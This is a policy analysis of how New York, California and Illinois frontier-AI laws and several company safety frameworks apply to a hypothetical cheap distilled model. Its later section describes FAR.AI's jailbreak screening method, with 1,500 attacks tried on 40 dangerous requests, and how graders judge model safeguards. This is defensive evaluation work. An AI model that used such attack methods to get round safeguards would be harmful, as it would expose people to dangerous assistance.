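| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | 10²⁶ and a cost of $100 million | $100 million in total training costs | Covered if they cost over $5 million |
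| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | No separate rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | No separate rule |

All three states' current laws probably don't cover the hypothetical small model. The amended New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) counts the computing used for a model's original training run and for any "material modifications" to an earlier model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same method for California. The company trained a new model on the flagship's answers, so the original training run is the small model's own, which used less than a tenth of the threshold amount of computing. If the company had instead made the small model by compressing the flagship, the flagship's training would plausibly count.

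A court might read the text more broadly, but the history of New York's law suggests a narrower reading. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes the Act as the governor first signed it, with a separate clause for smaller models distilled from frontier models. The law paired 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million. At that rate, the hypothetical small model would have cost about $8 million to train, which is above the clause's $5 million minimum, so the clause would have covered it. The amendment of March 2026, made before the law took effect, removed the clause and brought the definition closer to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

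California's legislators knew that they were leaving models out. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among the changes to the bill. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. A California department must now recommend changes to the law's scope each year, and New York's first report with recommendations is due in January 2028. That is slow, because a small model can match a recent flagship model's hacking ability within months.

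An Illinois bill offers a partial remedy for incidents. The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models within 72 hours, but only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. If someone used the hypothetical small model to make a weapon, this provision would not require its developer to report it.

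### What the state laws require

None of the three laws requires a company to put its flagship's safeguards on every frontier model. New York requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests its frontier models for catastrophic risk and how it applies protections "based on the results". In its statement of intent, the legislature calls for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law therefore supports matching protections to risk, even among the models it covers.

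A company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Under New York's law, the company decides what counts as substantial and explains in its framework how it makes that decision. OpenAI, for example, would initially decide whether an update like the August version of Sol needs a new report.

Old frontier models stay within the scope of a company's safety framework. New York's transparency rules require the company to review that framework every year, but they set no schedule for retesting a model after its release. A company could therefore comply while relying on old test results, unless its framework promised new ones. The same applies to small models that were above the threshold to begin with.

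The laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in much the same form. In New York and Illinois, the public source must be something "other than a foundation model", such as a book or website, so a company can't use this exception merely because a free, downloadable open-weight model would give the same dangerous answer. That is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, which makes allowance for existing models.

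These laws mostly don't cover harms that require little ability, whichever model causes them. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a chatbot encouraging a teenager to stop eating is far below that threshold.

### Company frameworks

Company frameworks rely more on a model's measured abilities, so they can cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more agreed later.

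Anthropic comes closest to covering all its models, because it tests each new one against its thresholds before release and includes every model in its Risk Reports. It would probably classify the hypothetical small model as CB-1, as it did Haiku 5.5, and give it biology filters.

For higher thresholds, Anthropic often uses results from larger models to judge smaller ones. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because more capable models had also fallen short. This saves a lot of testing, but it works only if the larger models are better at everything that matters for the threshold. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled to turn those predictions into new designs, so Anthropic's conclusion still seems reasonable. A distilled model might have a more worrying imbalance, with one dangerous skill almost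 intact and everything else much weaker.

Anthropic holds that a less capable model can still pose a risk of behaving in ways Anthropic didn't intend, so it assessed Haiku 5.5 for this risk. It rated the risk "low", the same rating it had given in its August 2026 Risk Report, when it raised its estimate from "very low".

Anthropic now uses its AI Safety Levels mainly as names for sets of protections. According to Anthropic's summary, Opus 5.5 has "ASL-3 protections" because Anthropic treats it as CB-1. The summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 instead name earlier models that had the same protections. Changing the labels hasn't brought older models such as Haiku 4.5 up to the same level of protection.

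OpenAI also rates models by their capabilities, including small ones such as Luna. Its framework would probably cover the invented small model if it scored high enough on the biology tests. But a High rating doesn't guarantee that a model gets the same safeguards as the flagship, and Luna has fewer safeguards than Sol.

Google DeepMind's framework is harder to apply to the small model. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "frontier AI models", and the company's *Frontier Safety* web page refers to "our most advanced AI models". A cheap distilled model may be neither. But the company promises to look for dangerous abilities throughout a model's lifecycle, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies protections as part of normal development, before models reach its critical thresholds. The company might well protect the small model, but its description of the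 framework's scope doesn't clearly commit it to doing so.

The state laws make these promises partly enforceable. New York forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows its framework. If the invented company included its small models in the framework, skipped the tests and claimed to have done them, it could be breaking the law, even though the law didn't require it to include those models. A company that limits its framework to frontier models avoids that risk, so the law may discourage broader promises, although a customer or journalist can still ask why the small models are missing.

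### FAR.AI's proposed minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is about how well a model's safeguards hold up, regardless of its developer's revenue. But FAR.AI wrote it for frontier models and plans to update its leaderboard with each major frontier release. Timm and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade other models' answers, but didn't test any small model's safeguards. The hypothetical small model would probably fall outside the standard, despite its knowledge of virology.

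The testing method would be easy to extend to other models because the attacks don't have to be adapted to each one. The first screening takes about 60,000 trials, with each of 1,500 attacks tried on 40 dangerous requests. At launch prices, and with answers of similar length, running it on Luna would cost about a fifth as much as on Sol.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the graders don't check whether an answer is correct. For flagships, Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade answers less as models become more capable. A weak model could fail the standard by confidently giving useless instructions. A version for small models would therefore also need a test of dangerous ability, such as the ones OpenAI uses for its High threshold. That version would cover the invented small model but not a model too weak to help a novice.

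FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require its standard when they buy AI services. A public agency that did this would need to list every model its staff can reach. If the contract required only the flagship to pass, the agency could still use one of the same company's small models that nobody had tested against the standard.
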